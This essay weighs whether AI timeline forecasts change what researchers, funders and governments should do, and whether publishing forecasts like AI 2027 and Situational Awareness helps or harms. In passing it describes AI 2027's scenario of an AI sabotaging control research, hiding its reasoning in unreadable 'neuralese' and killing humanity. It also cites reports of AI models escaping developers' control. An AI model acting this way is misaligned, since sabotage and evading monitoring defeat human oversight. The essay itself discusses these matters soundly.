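According to an argument on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, it would take researchers about 18 months at any given time to implement their best existing idea, run some basic tests and deploy it. If AI takes off sooner than that, they need to use what they have. If they have longer, they should search for better ideas and run whichever experiments most improve their understanding. That advice is the same whether they have ten years or a hundred, even though the difference may greatly affect humanity's chances of survival.

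On this view, recruitment depends mainly on whether AGI is more than about five years away. A brilliant beginner may need three to five years of study before making important progress, while an experienced researcher can contribute at once but may have little room to improve. If AGI is more than about five years away, the field should invest heavily in recruiting and mentoring beginners. Whether it is 10 or 30 years away again makes little difference.

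Some readers objected, as McAleese might, that the date affects which experiments will turn out to be relevant. The argument's defender answered that researchers would do better to forecast the type of AI directly. But forecasting the type of AI is hard to separate from forecasting the date. If the world lost the ability to make advanced chips, for example, AGI would take longer to arrive, and researchers would have more time to invent alternatives to today's methods.

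When the argument appeared, most forecasters were very confident that AI would not take off within 18 months, so it implied that alignment researchers could ignore timelines. If Lifland and colleagues are right, there is a good chance that AI will surpass top human experts before June 2028, 18 months from December 2026, and alignment researchers should already be putting their best existing ideas into practice. Researchers who trust LEAP's median of 2050 should mostly keep looking for better ideas. Given these newer forecasts and the same threshold, the argument implies that researchers can ignore most disputes about the 2030s and 2040s but need to know how likely AI is to take off in the next year or two.

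### Expensive projects and slow ones

The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Brundage that the date can determine how much to spend even when it doesn't determine what to do. Some projects could use nearly all the money available to philanthropists worried about AI. When a project would help only if AGI arrives in the next ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles the amount worth spending on the project.

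Suppose a project would be worth $4 billion to a funder if AGI arrived within ten years and nothing otherwise. The funder should pay up to $600 million if the probability of AGI in that period is 15%, and up to $1.2 billion if it is 30%. If the project costs $1 billion, a forecast that raised the probability from 15% to 30% would therefore change whether the funder should go ahead.

Brundage asked for real examples. Shulman suggested funding a preferred AI company, investing in chip production and spending on US politics, each of which could absorb billions of dollars a year. He also mentioned protective equipment and better detection of new diseases, because funders compare such projects with work on AI. Brundage accepted that the case for funding a company or its computing power could depend more on timelines than the case for the policies he had in mind, and said he would mention it as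 a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the essay. He still thought the effect was smaller than it looked. Funding a preferred company could make sense on longer timelines too, since it might improve norms and policies, and if it was a mistake, that would probably be because it accelerated competition.

Buying up chip companies is an even more extreme example, and its appeal depends on the date only over a short range. High prices would encourage other producers to expand within about two years, and new companies would enter the market within about five. So the purchase might look attractive if AGI was less than five years away, but it would make little sense whether AGI was 30 or 100 years away.

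Shulman's other objection applies to many more people, because it concerns any project that takes a long time. If someone's median estimate is that AGI is 20 years away, a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect has less than an even chance of being ready first, so it is less than half as important as it would otherwise be. Forecasts over decades therefore matter for choosing long projects, even though they hardly affect the choice of alignment experiments.

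Funders do seem to reason this way. A supporter of reprogenetics, which aims to use reproductive technology to raise human intelligence, reports that funders have several times declined to support it because they think AGI is coming too soon. Suppose such a project needs 20 years. If the chance of AGI by then is 90%, the project has a 10% chance of finishing in time. If the chance of AGI is 40%, the project has a 60% chance and is worth six times as much. Anyone comparing slow projects like this one with faster work on AI needs at least a rough forecast of when AGI will arrive.

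### When to campaign for a pause

Elmore says that campaigning for a pause suits almost any timeline, since the request doesn't depend on exactly how capable AI has become. Michael Dickens, who replied in support, thought that slowing AI down, particularly through an international treaty, would work in more possible futures than any other plan, but he admitted that a treaty seemed hard to achieve. That difficulty applies whenever transformative AI arrives, so a pause campaign could suit almost any timeline and still do little to reduce risk.

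A reader writing as calebp disagreed that such a campaign was robust. He said that if he were working on a pause, he would want to know how soon to expect "warning shots" (AI incidents that frighten people into taking the danger seriously), whether they would come before society had lost control, and how quickly to use the campaign's money and people. Another reader, David Kristoffersson, raised Shulman's argument, from a podcast interview, that pushing for a pause too early may spoil the chance of getting one later, when AI is improving extremely fast and a pause would do the most good.

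Elmore thought trying to time a campaign this precisely was too clever. She expected warning shots to help mainly if people had already heard of a pause and understood how it might prevent such incidents. She also expected PauseAI to gain influence by campaigning. Will Aldred supported her by quoting the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger on a finding that after US presidents get laws through Congress, it becomes easier for them to pass more.

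If campaigning builds influence, campaigners should start now on almost any timeline, but if it uses influence up, they need to know when a pause would be most valuable. The evidence about presidents gives Elmore only limited support, because it concerns presidents who succeeded. A movement that wins a pause may well become more powerful, but that doesn't show what happens to a movement that asks for years without getting one. Elmore's point about familiarity is stronger, because people can get used to an idea before anyone adopts it. Campaigners could therefore start explaining the idea of a pause now and still use forecasts to decide when to spend most of their money.

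### Policies that suit any date

In *Import AI 405* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, divided policies by whether people would regret them if powerful AI arrived late. He had so far supported "no regret" measures, which he thought would be useful whether it arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. These were independent testing of AI systems, better government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity generation, and better security at the leading AI companies.

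Clark then asked whether these would be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not". He described three stronger measures that would make more sense on such a short timeline:

- AI companies could adopt security so strict that it made work extremely unpleasant for their employees. If AI arrived late, this would have slowed progress at great expense, and companies might react by abandoning strict security altogether.
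- Governments could require independent testing before a company releases a model. This would add friction to AI development and could cause a political backlash.
- Advocates could publicise or demonstrate specific ways to misuse AI. If the dangers didn't materialise, people might ignore later warnings, and a demonstration could also give someone the idea of trying the misuse.

Security and testing are on both of Clark's lists. The date affects how much inconvenience companies should accept to protect their models, but not whether they should protect them. His argument therefore resembles Shulman's, with regulation and inconvenience in place of money. Whether a measure is free of regret also depends on a person's goals. Someone who wants a pause in AI development, as Elmore does, could object to new chip factories however long AI takes to arrive.

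Sarma and colleagues similarly divide government measures by whether they depend on timelines. They list technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking AI's progress and forums for international coordination as valuable whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. These would remain useful even if developers switched to a completely different type of AI. By contrast, a government that imposes strict near-term safety requirements is assuming that transformative AI will arrive soon, while one that waits to see what happens to jobs is assuming that it won't.

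They also suggest that governments can often respond to events instead of predictions. The table shows what they think should determine when governments act in three areas, and what governments would have to do in advance.

| Policy area | What should set the timing | What takes time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | What AI systems demonstrate they can do | Trusted access to new models and the skill to test them |
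| Research and competitiveness | Nothing; support should be continuous | Research programmes, skilled workers and computing infrastructure |
| Jobs and welfare | Observed job losses, wages and productivity | Unemployment insurance, retraining and portable benefits |

A government that responds to events as they happen doesn't need an exact date, but only if it can respond faster than the problem grows. It can increase unemployment payments after people lose their jobs if it already has the money and the legal authority. If it needs years to pass the laws, it has to begin before the job losses, and a forecast can help it decide when. Even a clear signal may not prompt action. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has passed several milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and that no single one caused a dramatic change in policy.

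They still see a use for forecasting within this approach. With better indicators, officials can know what to watch and when to reconsider policies that assume an early or late arrival. That is some evidence of the kind Brundage asked for, since the same measurements could help officials assess current risks. It supports measuring AI's progress more than it supports estimating the year AGI will arrive.

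A robust option is most likely to exist when work becomes useful within months and stays useful for years, or when a planner can spread money across several projects. For example, a government that trains people to test AI models can use them on this year's models and on much more capable ones later. A robust option is harder to find for one person choosing a career, because nobody can work and study full-time at once. It is also harder to find when a measure strong enough for an early arrival would be a heavy burden if AI came late, as with Clark's strictest security.

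Robust options may also take too long to put in place. Sarma and colleagues warn that if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some heads of AI companies predict, many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready. They conclude that governments should start immediately and prioritize whatever they can do quickly. Yet they also write that the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 has limited operational consequence, which is hard to reconcile with their warning. If work began today on a testing agency that takes three years to build, it would be ready around the end of 2029, in time for AI that arrives in 2030 but much too late for AI that arrives in 2027.

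## The view that publishing a forecast reduces risk in itself

Even if the best plans for reducing AI risk barely depend on when transformative AI arrives, someone still has to carry them out. Supporters of publishing forecasts think a public forecast can make more people willing to do so and help coordinate those who already are. For example, a government may need pressure from voters before it pays for a plan that its own experts recommend.

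### Attention

Many people accept that AI might be dangerous one day but do nothing, because a danger without a date rarely feels urgent. If a forecaster says that dangerous AI could arrive in three years, a legislator can compare that with the next election, and a student with the end of a degree. Some of them will look into the subject, some of those will conclude that the danger is real, and a few will do something useful, such as changing careers or pressing a politician for safety rules.

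Most people drop out at each step, but a large audience can make up for that. Suppose a million people read a forecast, it persuades 1% of them, and 1% of those go to work on AI safety. The field gains a hundred people. With a thousand readers and the same rates, it would probably gain nobody.

A story may hold attention better than a probability distribution. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, published in August 2026 but recorded some months earlier, Lifland argued that a scenario feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to finish reading it.

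### Common knowledge

Publicity can also make a forecast common knowledge, which means that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows about it, and so on. A legislator who privately worries about AI may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and fifty colleagues may be doing the same. Once a forecast has been on the front page, each of them knows that the others have seen it, which makes the subject easier to raise.

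Two AI companies could have the same problem. In this invented example, both privately accept a forecast that dangerous AI is close. The table shows how good each outcome is for a company, on an arbitrary scale.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 2 | 1 |

Each company does best if both pause and worst if it pauses alone. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so it should pause only if *p* is above one half.

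Suppose each company reads the forecast in a confidential memo and thinks there is only a 30% chance that its rival will pause. Both will race, although each would rather pause if the other did too. If the same forecast is published, and each company hears the other's chief executive take it seriously, both might raise their estimates to 70% and pause. Neither has learned anything new about AI, so the whole benefit comes from publicity.

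This works only if the companies prefer a joint pause. If racing while the rival pauses were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would be worth 1 + 3*p*, which is more than the 3*p* from pausing, whatever the rival does. Both companies could then know everything about the danger and each other's fears and still race. They would need an enforceable agreement.

### Coordination around a date or an indicator

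People who are ready to act together also have to agree on when to act. A law that requires tests for dangerous AI is of little use until researchers have designed the tests and an agency has trained people to run them. If the lawmakers, the researchers and the agency plan separately, they might each plan for a different year. A well-known forecast gives them an obvious year to plan for together, even if none of them thinks it is exactly right.

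AI companies could agree on an indicator instead of a date. For example, they might promise to admit outside inspectors once AI makes their engineers ten times as productive. That promise would take effect whether they reached the threshold in 2027 or 2032. But companies measure their own engineers' productivity, so outsiders would need access to the figures.

A scenario can similarly draw attention to a particular decision. In *AI 2027*, the leading company lets its AI think in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't read, which makes the AI harder to monitor. Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped that researchers facing this choice in real life would recognise it as the decision that doomed humanity in the story. A researcher who objected would then have less to explain, because colleagues would already know the argument.

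### What AI 2027 set out to do

*AI 2027* has probably reached more people than any other timeline forecast, so it is the best available test of these ideas. The story begins in mid-2025. By early 2026, AI has made software progress at the leading American company 1.5 times as fast as it would be with humans alone. In early 2027 the company has nearly automated coding, and China steals its model. AI then improves itself so quickly that it reaches superintelligence by the end of the year.

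Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to control it. Someone quits and leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the company slows down a little, switches to a safer design and succeeds, partly by luck. Lifland told AXRP that the group had tried to write a good ending that relied less on luck, but could not make the politics realistic.

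He wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen also worked on the project full-time, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

Lifland thought people often talked about an AI takeover without working through how one would happen, and he wanted to give them a concrete story to build on or dispute. He also hoped it would reach a wide audience and help those who agreed with it decide what to work on. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, hoped either to make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible or to get people to explain specifically why they disagreed. The group offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

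### How far it reached

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, made a video adaptation that reached many more people than the original website did. The charity had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The AI Futures Project also ran tabletop exercises, four-hour games in which 8 to 14 players act as the US president, China, the head of an AI company and others. The other figures in this table come from AI Futures Project (2025), which is a fundraising page, and from Kokotajlo and colleagues.

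| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Website visitors in the first few weeks | Almost 1 million |
| Views of a podcast interview with the authors in those weeks | 166,000 |
| Views of the 80,000 Hours video by the end of 2025 | 8.9 million |
| Tabletop exercises run by 2025 | About 35 |
| Players who said an exercise had shifted their career path | 2 |

The large audience figures include everyone who opened the web page or the video, however little they read or watched. The average viewer watched 29% of the video, or about ten minutes. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later interview with Kokotajlo, describe *AI 2027* as "read by millions", but the number of visitors in the first weeks doesn't show how many read to the end. 80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watched the video or whether they changed their behaviour. It guesses that an hour of watching is worth between 1/300 and 1/3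 as much as an hour spent reading its website. The video cost about $160,000, or 11 cents per hour watched, so the charity considers it reasonable value for money even at the low end of that range.

The last figure in the table shows that only two players reported changing their plans, while thirty-five exercises would have had between 280 and 490 places for players. The true number may be higher, since the page mentions only people who told the organisers. But these two changed their plans after spending hours in a small group, which is very different from reading a forecast online.

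Lifland put the overall response to *AI 2027* at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Most of it was positive, and some people who disagreed with the forecast still thought it was worth reading. He believed many readers had come to see an early arrival of transformative AI as possible. He also described people entering AI safety because of the forecast, though he didn't estimate how many. He thought many of them probably understood the danger better than if they had come to the field another way.

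Lifland was disappointed by how little good work followed *AI 2027*, and had wanted more of the many people who knew about it to add to it. Some people submitted alternative scenarios, but these were less exciting than the group had hoped. Critics did find faults in the timelines model, and the group corrected them.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a sequel to *AI 2027* by the same authors, describes a scenario in which the US and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance, so superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls this approach "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might work. The sequel is closer than *AI 2027* to a plan governments could coordinate on, because it sets out what they should do.

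Some money followed the publicity. By September 2025 the AI Futures Project had raised about $4.5 million from a grantmaker and private donors. A grant programme run through Alexander's blog also gave $30,000 to a project that explains AGI to European policymakers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Project* says the reception of *AI 2027* in the United States encouraged this grant. The grant is a documented case of publicity influencing a decision, although Alexander was not an independent reader.

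### Readers in government

The best-known reader of *AI 2027* is the US vice president, J. D. Vance. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo about the scenario in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a *New York Times* podcast episode from May 2025, and interviewed Vance within days. In the part of the Vance interview reproduced in the newsletter Faster, Please!, Vance imagined a world without cybersecurity, said he was worried, and added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

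This is good evidence that Vance read at least some of *AI 2027*. It doesn't show that he was less worried before reading it, or that he did anything differently afterwards.

Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. One reader on LessWrong took this as proof that *AI 2027* had completely failed to make the White House take a pause seriously. Another thought that getting a vice president even to consider a pause was an immense success for any piece of writing, since American policymakers had been preoccupied with competition from China for over a decade. The second reader is right that Vance could have dismissed the idea, but nobody knows what he would have said if he had never seen the scenario.

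His answer also shows the limits of common knowledge. Vance's difficulty was that he couldn't count on China to pause, and a forecast that only Americans discuss doesn't change that. *AI 2027* did reach some Chinese readers. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* analyses nine examples from the mainstream press, forums, personal blogs and the video site Bilibili. But this coverage is weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe, and even weaker evidence of what they think American officials believe.

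Vance's later record doesn't clearly show that *AI 2027* influenced him. In September, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that he had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In October, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that he would be a member of the new group. The group's name suggests that the White House now takes superintelligence seriously, but that could easily have happened without *AI 2027*, because officials had just seen AI models escape their developers' control. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) had already described secret work on safety measures.

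There is less evidence about other officials. Congressional staffers have played the tabletop exercise, and the AI Futures Project planned several sessions for senior officials in Washington in May 2025. 80,000 Hours reports that someone interviewing important people found that *AI 2027* was the one thing that had "cut through". None of this shows that an official changed a decision. Showing that would require policy drafts from before and after the official encountered the forecast, or the official's own account of what they had otherwise planned to do.

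One forum reader therefore argued that Kokotajlo should spend less time on research and more on meeting the 100 to 1,000 most important people, learning their political constraints and answering their objections. If such meetings are the best way to influence policy, a famous forecast may be useful mainly for getting its authors into them.

### Do forecasts change public opinion?

There is little direct evidence on whether hearing an early date makes people more worried about AI or more willing to regulate it. Surveys usually measure what people expect and what they support without first showing some of them a forecast, so they can show that two opinions tend to go together, but not that a forecast caused either one.

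The most suggestive results come from AIMS, a repeated survey of nationally representative samples of Americans. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that people increasingly expected sentient AI to arrive soon. Between 2021 and 2023, they also came to see AI as more of a threat and became more willing to ban technologies related to AI sentience. This would fit with the idea that expecting AI sooner makes people more concerned. But the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could have both shortened people's timelines and frightened them.

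*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examined whether perceived risk and trust predict support for slowing AI down or banning some advanced kinds of it. It used answers from 1,099 Americans in the 2023 survey and controlled for politics, income, education and exposure to AI news. Even if the link between perceived risk and support is strong, someone would still have to show that an early forecast makes people perceive more risk.

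A forecast like *AI 2027* had room to change expectations. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports a Swedish survey from the second half of 2024, in which 1,026 of the 4,046 people invited took part. Many respondents thought it would take more than twenty years to develop machines that could do every job as well as humans, or superintelligent machines beyond human control.

Most Americans already supported regulating AI, so there was less room to win people over. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews polls, all from before *AI 2027*, in which a majority of the public favoured regulation and concern outweighed excitement. If publicity affects policy, it probably does so by making AI a higher priority for people who would already support regulation. Polls that measure only support for regulation could miss that effect.

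### The date, the story and the danger

Even if *AI 2027* changed minds, the date may not be the reason. 80,000 Hours lists more than a dozen reasons why its video did well, including a gripping story, cinematic filming, a charming presenter, careful testing of titles and an email to 500,000 subscribers. It also suspects that the topic itself attracts viewers. The BBC World Service had an unusually popular video about *AI 2027*, and one YouTuber's video about it did about eight times as well as her average.

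The charity's next video, about the "MechaHitler" episode in which the chatbot Grok misbehaved, had the same presenter and a similar budget. It had 2.7 million views, less than a third as many as the *AI 2027* video, but viewers watched more of it on average (35%, compared with 29%). So an AI safety video can reach millions without a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. The forecast date might explain part of the difference in views, but the *AI 2027* video also had three more months to collect views, a more emotional ending and the novelty of a new channel.

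Some readers valued the scenario while rejecting its timeline. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, donated to the AI Futures Project although he expected substantially slower progress. He found the story "scarily plausible" and said it had made him more aware of questions such as whether an AI would try to align its successor with its own goals. That benefit came from the account of how things could go wrong, and he might have gained as much from a version set in 2035.

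The year in the name seems to have affected what people talked about. Lifland thinks the name is partly why readers focused more than the group expected on when AGI would arrive. The *New York Times* headlined Douthat's interview "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". A date can therefore attract people to an argument about danger and then distract them from it.

An experiment could separate these effects fairly cheaply. Researchers could give randomly chosen people the same story set in 2027, set in 2035, or without dates, and give another group only the argument that AI is dangerous. They could then measure concern and support for regulation, and check a few months later whether anyone had written to a politician or applied for a job. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to conclude that *AI 2027* attracted a great deal of attention, but not that the date was responsible for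 most of it.

### The choice of 2027 for the title

The title gave a year earlier than any of the authors' medians for AGI. Even Kokotajlo's was 2028, and Lifland's, according to the AI Futures Project, was 2031. Alexander announced the scenario with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that they had kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year and changing it would be annoying. He suggested thinking of the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning that events would probably go more slowly. Lifland likewise says that moving the story by a year or two would have been a lot of work.

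Those are reasons for setting the story in 2027, but the authors could still have left the year out of the title. Kokotajlo has said his first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his successful 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like". His second was "Crunchtime 2027" and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Others persuaded him that the title should be short and include the year. In hindsight, he thinks only his third choice would have been better than the published title, and even its proposed web address contained 2027.

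One critic on LessWrong accused the AI 2027 team of pretending to be prophets, and said they were gaining attention now but would lose credibility when 2027 came. Defenders replied that the website clearly stated the team's uncertainty, and that people who believe AI could arrive so soon should say so loudly, so that others can prepare and can correct them if they are wrong. They also said the scenario is mostly about the path to powerful AI and has only a few paragraphs on what superintelligence would be like, so an alternative title about superintelligence would have described it badly. Another defender argued that if AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the team, and that if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped.

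The last argument overlooks that the title could have left out the year. A statement of uncertainty on the website helps only those who read it, while the title reaches everyone who hears of the work. Several newspapers reported 2027 as a confident prediction, and in early 2026 the group added a paragraph to the foreword to correct this. The title was an accurate label for a story set in 2027, but it was a poor summary of the group's views in April 2025, and that will remain true even if AGI arrives in 2027.

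### Whether publication value needs accuracy

A forecast can draw useful attention even if its date is wrong. If *AI 2027* persuades a student to study AI safety and transformative AI arrives in 2032, the student's work is still useful, and there has been more time to do it. The forecast's account of the danger matters more than its date. If AI isn't dangerous, or if the scenario misleads readers about what the danger is, the extra attention could be worthless even if the date is right. The benefit also depends on readers trusting the forecaster, and a forecaster who exaggerates for effect may lose both that trust and the audience for later warnings.

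Common knowledge depends on people expecting others to take the forecast seriously. The two companies in the example could pause because of a mistaken forecast that both respected, or ignore a correct one because each expected the other to dismiss it. A forecaster's track record helps because it gives everyone the same reason to listen. *AI 2027* had this advantage because many of the predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 post had come true.

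Accuracy matters most when groups coordinate around a date. If lawmakers, researchers and a testing agency all plan for 2029 and transformative AI arrives in 2027, none will be ready. If each had guessed separately, at least one might have prepared in time.

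## The view that published forecasts can raise the risk

A public forecast reaches people who want to slow AI down, but it also reaches investors, rival companies and military planners. If these groups believe transformative AI is close, some may try to build it sooner. If the forecast date passes without transformative AI arriving, people may ignore the next warning.

Forecasts can change the outcomes they predict, an effect called reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues think optimistic AI forecasts may speed up development by attracting money and talent, and pessimistic ones may slow it by reducing investment. Their main example of a forecast that shaped an industry is Moore's law.

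### How Moore's law became a target

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted how many components a chip should have to make each component as cheap as possible. He concluded from five data points that the number was doubling every year, and he predicted that this would continue for a decade, taking it from about 64 to about 65,000. In 1975 Intel, which Moore had since co-founded, was preparing a memory chip with some 32,000 components, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, so his prediction was one doubling too high.

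At first, Moore's law was just a good forecast. In 1975, Moore slowed the predicted pace to a doubling every two years. He later told Mollick (2006), who wrote a history of the law, that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around it at the time.

That changed as Intel came to depend on other companies for new materials and manufacturing equipment. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) describes how Moore and his closest associates promoted the law across the industry and created national and international roadmaps to set the pace of progress. An equipment maker that trusted the roadmap could spend years developing a machine, confident that chip makers would be ready to buy it. When enough companies did this, the next generation of chips arrived on schedule partly because suppliers had expected it to. By 1996 Moore was calling the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

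Mollick gives much of the credit to competition. In the 1970s a few American companies made most memory chips, and if they all ran into trouble, the whole generation of chips came late. Then Japanese companies entered the market. American companies delayed their 64K chips (about 64,000 bits) by trying ambitious new techniques, while their Japanese rivals improved an older design and started selling almost two years earlier. Whoever sold first could cut costs by producing in volume, so latecomers had high costs just as prices were falling. That pressure would have existed even if nobody had heard of Moore's law. Mollick also notes that the law looks more accurate than it was because people revised it whenever the industry changed.

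Belief in Moore's law also could not keep it going indefinitely. From the early 2000s, smaller transistors no longer automatically ran faster and used less power, and printing them became more expensive. The industry eventually stopped updating its international roadmap. Moore's law is good evidence that a shared forecast can help companies do something feasible and profitable on time, but weaker evidence that such a forecast can make them do it much faster.

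An AGI date is also a worse target than Moore's law. Equipment makers could use the chip roadmap to see what they needed to have ready and when, while "AGI by 2027" doesn't specify what to build. METR's trend in time horizons is closer to Moore's law, because an AI company can see from it how much its next model has to improve to stay on the line. An early AGI date is more likely to speed up AI by changing what investors and rivals think is at stake.

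### Money and rivalry

Suppose, as an invented example, that an investor could spend $10 billion on a data centre whose chips will last five years. The data centre will earn $50 billion if AGI arrives in that time and $5 billion if it doesn't, so the investment breaks even when the probability of AGI within five years is about 11%. An investor who thinks the probability is 5% should not build, since the expected earnings are only $7.25 billion. If a forecast raises the investor's estimate to 20%, the expected earnings rise to $14 billion and the investor should build. This is true even if the investor still thinks AGI is unlikely in that time and has no view about whether it is safe.

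One reader who replied to Elmore worried that an investor who came to believe in short timelines, but not in the danger, would rush money into the AI race and shorten timelines further.

Governments and companies may also care more about a small lead if AGI is close. A country that is six months behind in AI has plenty of time to catch up if AGI is 20 years away. If AGI is two years away, its leaders may think they will lose permanently unless they cut corners now.

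Publicity can therefore end a pause as well as make one possible. In the earlier example, each of the two AI companies does better by pausing only if its rival is more than 50% likely to pause. Suppose each initially puts that likelihood at 60%, so both pause. Then a widely read forecast describes how much power the first company to reach AGI will have. Each company guesses that the other will now be tempted, lowers its estimate to 40%, and races. Whether a forecast helps or harms here depends on whether readers focus mainly on the danger or on the power to be gained.

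Brundage recalled that in about 2017 many people in effective altruism, a movement that funds and staffs much of the work on AI risk, were reluctant to talk publicly about short timelines for these reasons. He said the mood had shifted by 2022.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) warns that people use the claim that AGI is imminent to argue for fast investment and light regulation. It contends that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. If so, the search for investment also produces some early forecasts, because a company that needs money has a reason to announce an early date. But this can't explain every early forecast. In 2011, long before the current boom, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the paper's own examples, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

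### "Situational Awareness" and the fund that followed

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher. He says it was for asking outsiders for feedback on a safety document that the company considered sensitive, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and complained that "virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI". He gave readers reasons to be careful, warning that AI companies had weak security and that nobody knew how to control superintelligence. But he also gave them reasons to race, arguing that the United States had to stay ahead of China and predicting that the government would end up running an AGI project.

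Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund alongside the essays and gave it the same name. Goldman reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (2025) that it held $1.5 billion by October 2025. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) found that its disclosed shares were mostly in companies that supply electricity and computing power rather than companies that build AI models. Fortune (2026) also reported that by July the fund had grown to $45 billion and was borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of its own to bet on chip and data-centre companies.

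With that much borrowing, a 20–25% fall in the shares is enough to wipe out a fund's own money. The fund lost most of its value that month and sold its portfolio to the investment firm Citadel. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the fund was back with a $400 million bet. In November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* described plans to rebuild the fund and resume trading with borrowed money.

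This case shows that an early forecast can attract billions of dollars, but it is much weaker evidence that the forecast made AI arrive sooner. When a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the sellers. The company gains only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money for new data centres or power plants. Large technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and some of the fund's investors would probably have bet on AI anyway. Rising share prices may also explain much of the fund's growth.

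The collapse doesn't show that Aschenbrenner was wrong about 2027, since a heavily indebted fund can fail even if its long-run forecast is correct. But people had started calling him the "Nostradamus of AI", and some of them may now trust other forecasters less. His fund also made his motives harder to judge. He had put money behind his beliefs, which suggests that he was sincere, but he stood to profit if others came to share them.

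His influence on governments is harder to establish. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. The proposal resembles the project in the essays, but the commission's job is to assess competition with China, and it could have come up with the idea without him.

### Mechanize

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI and publishes forecasts, to found Mechanize. In their launch statement, they said the company would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". They noted that the world's workers together earn about $60 trillion a year, and that AI models could not yet do most of this work because they were unreliable and bad at carrying out long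 plans.

Many people in AI safety were dismayed, because donors had supported Epoch partly to help the world prepare for advanced AI. But a belief that advanced AI would arrive soon doesn't seem to have motivated the founders. In an Epoch podcast from around that time, Erdil said his median estimate for sustained economic growth above 5% a year was about 35 years away, and he guessed that Barnett would say 15 or 20. These dates were much later than those in *AI 2027*.

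The founders' research may still have helped them. Someone who studies why AI can't yet do ordinary jobs will learn what is missing and can then start a company to supply it. In that case the harm came from informing value, because a forecast helps its readers choose better actions by their own standards, and some readers want to automate work as fast as possible. Keeping Epoch's forecasts confidential would not have prevented this, because the founders had worked on them.

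Mechanize may not have changed the date much either. AI companies were already paying other suppliers for training environments, and the founders might have started a similar company without working at Epoch. In a later essay, *The future of AI is already written*, they argued that people can hasten full automation but can't prevent it. Even if they are right, hastening it could do harm by giving safety researchers less time. The founders expect automation to make people vastly richer, so they would consider its earlier arrival a benefit.

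### When a named year passes

Toby Ord warns that when forecasters give a single year, people treat it as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many people encountered *AI 2027* as a precise prediction. The damage to credibility could spread from its authors to everyone who works on AI risk.

Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster and a sceptic are equally likely to be right. The forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and the sceptic gives 5%. If 2027 passes without AGI, the reader's trust in the forecaster should fall from 50% to 42%, because the forecaster had given that outcome a 70% chance and the sceptic had given it 95%.

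A second reader who saw only a headline might think the forecaster was 95% sure of AGI by the end of 2027. The same uneventful year should then cut that reader's trust from 50% to 5%. Both readers are reasoning correctly, but the second is wrong about what the forecaster predicted.

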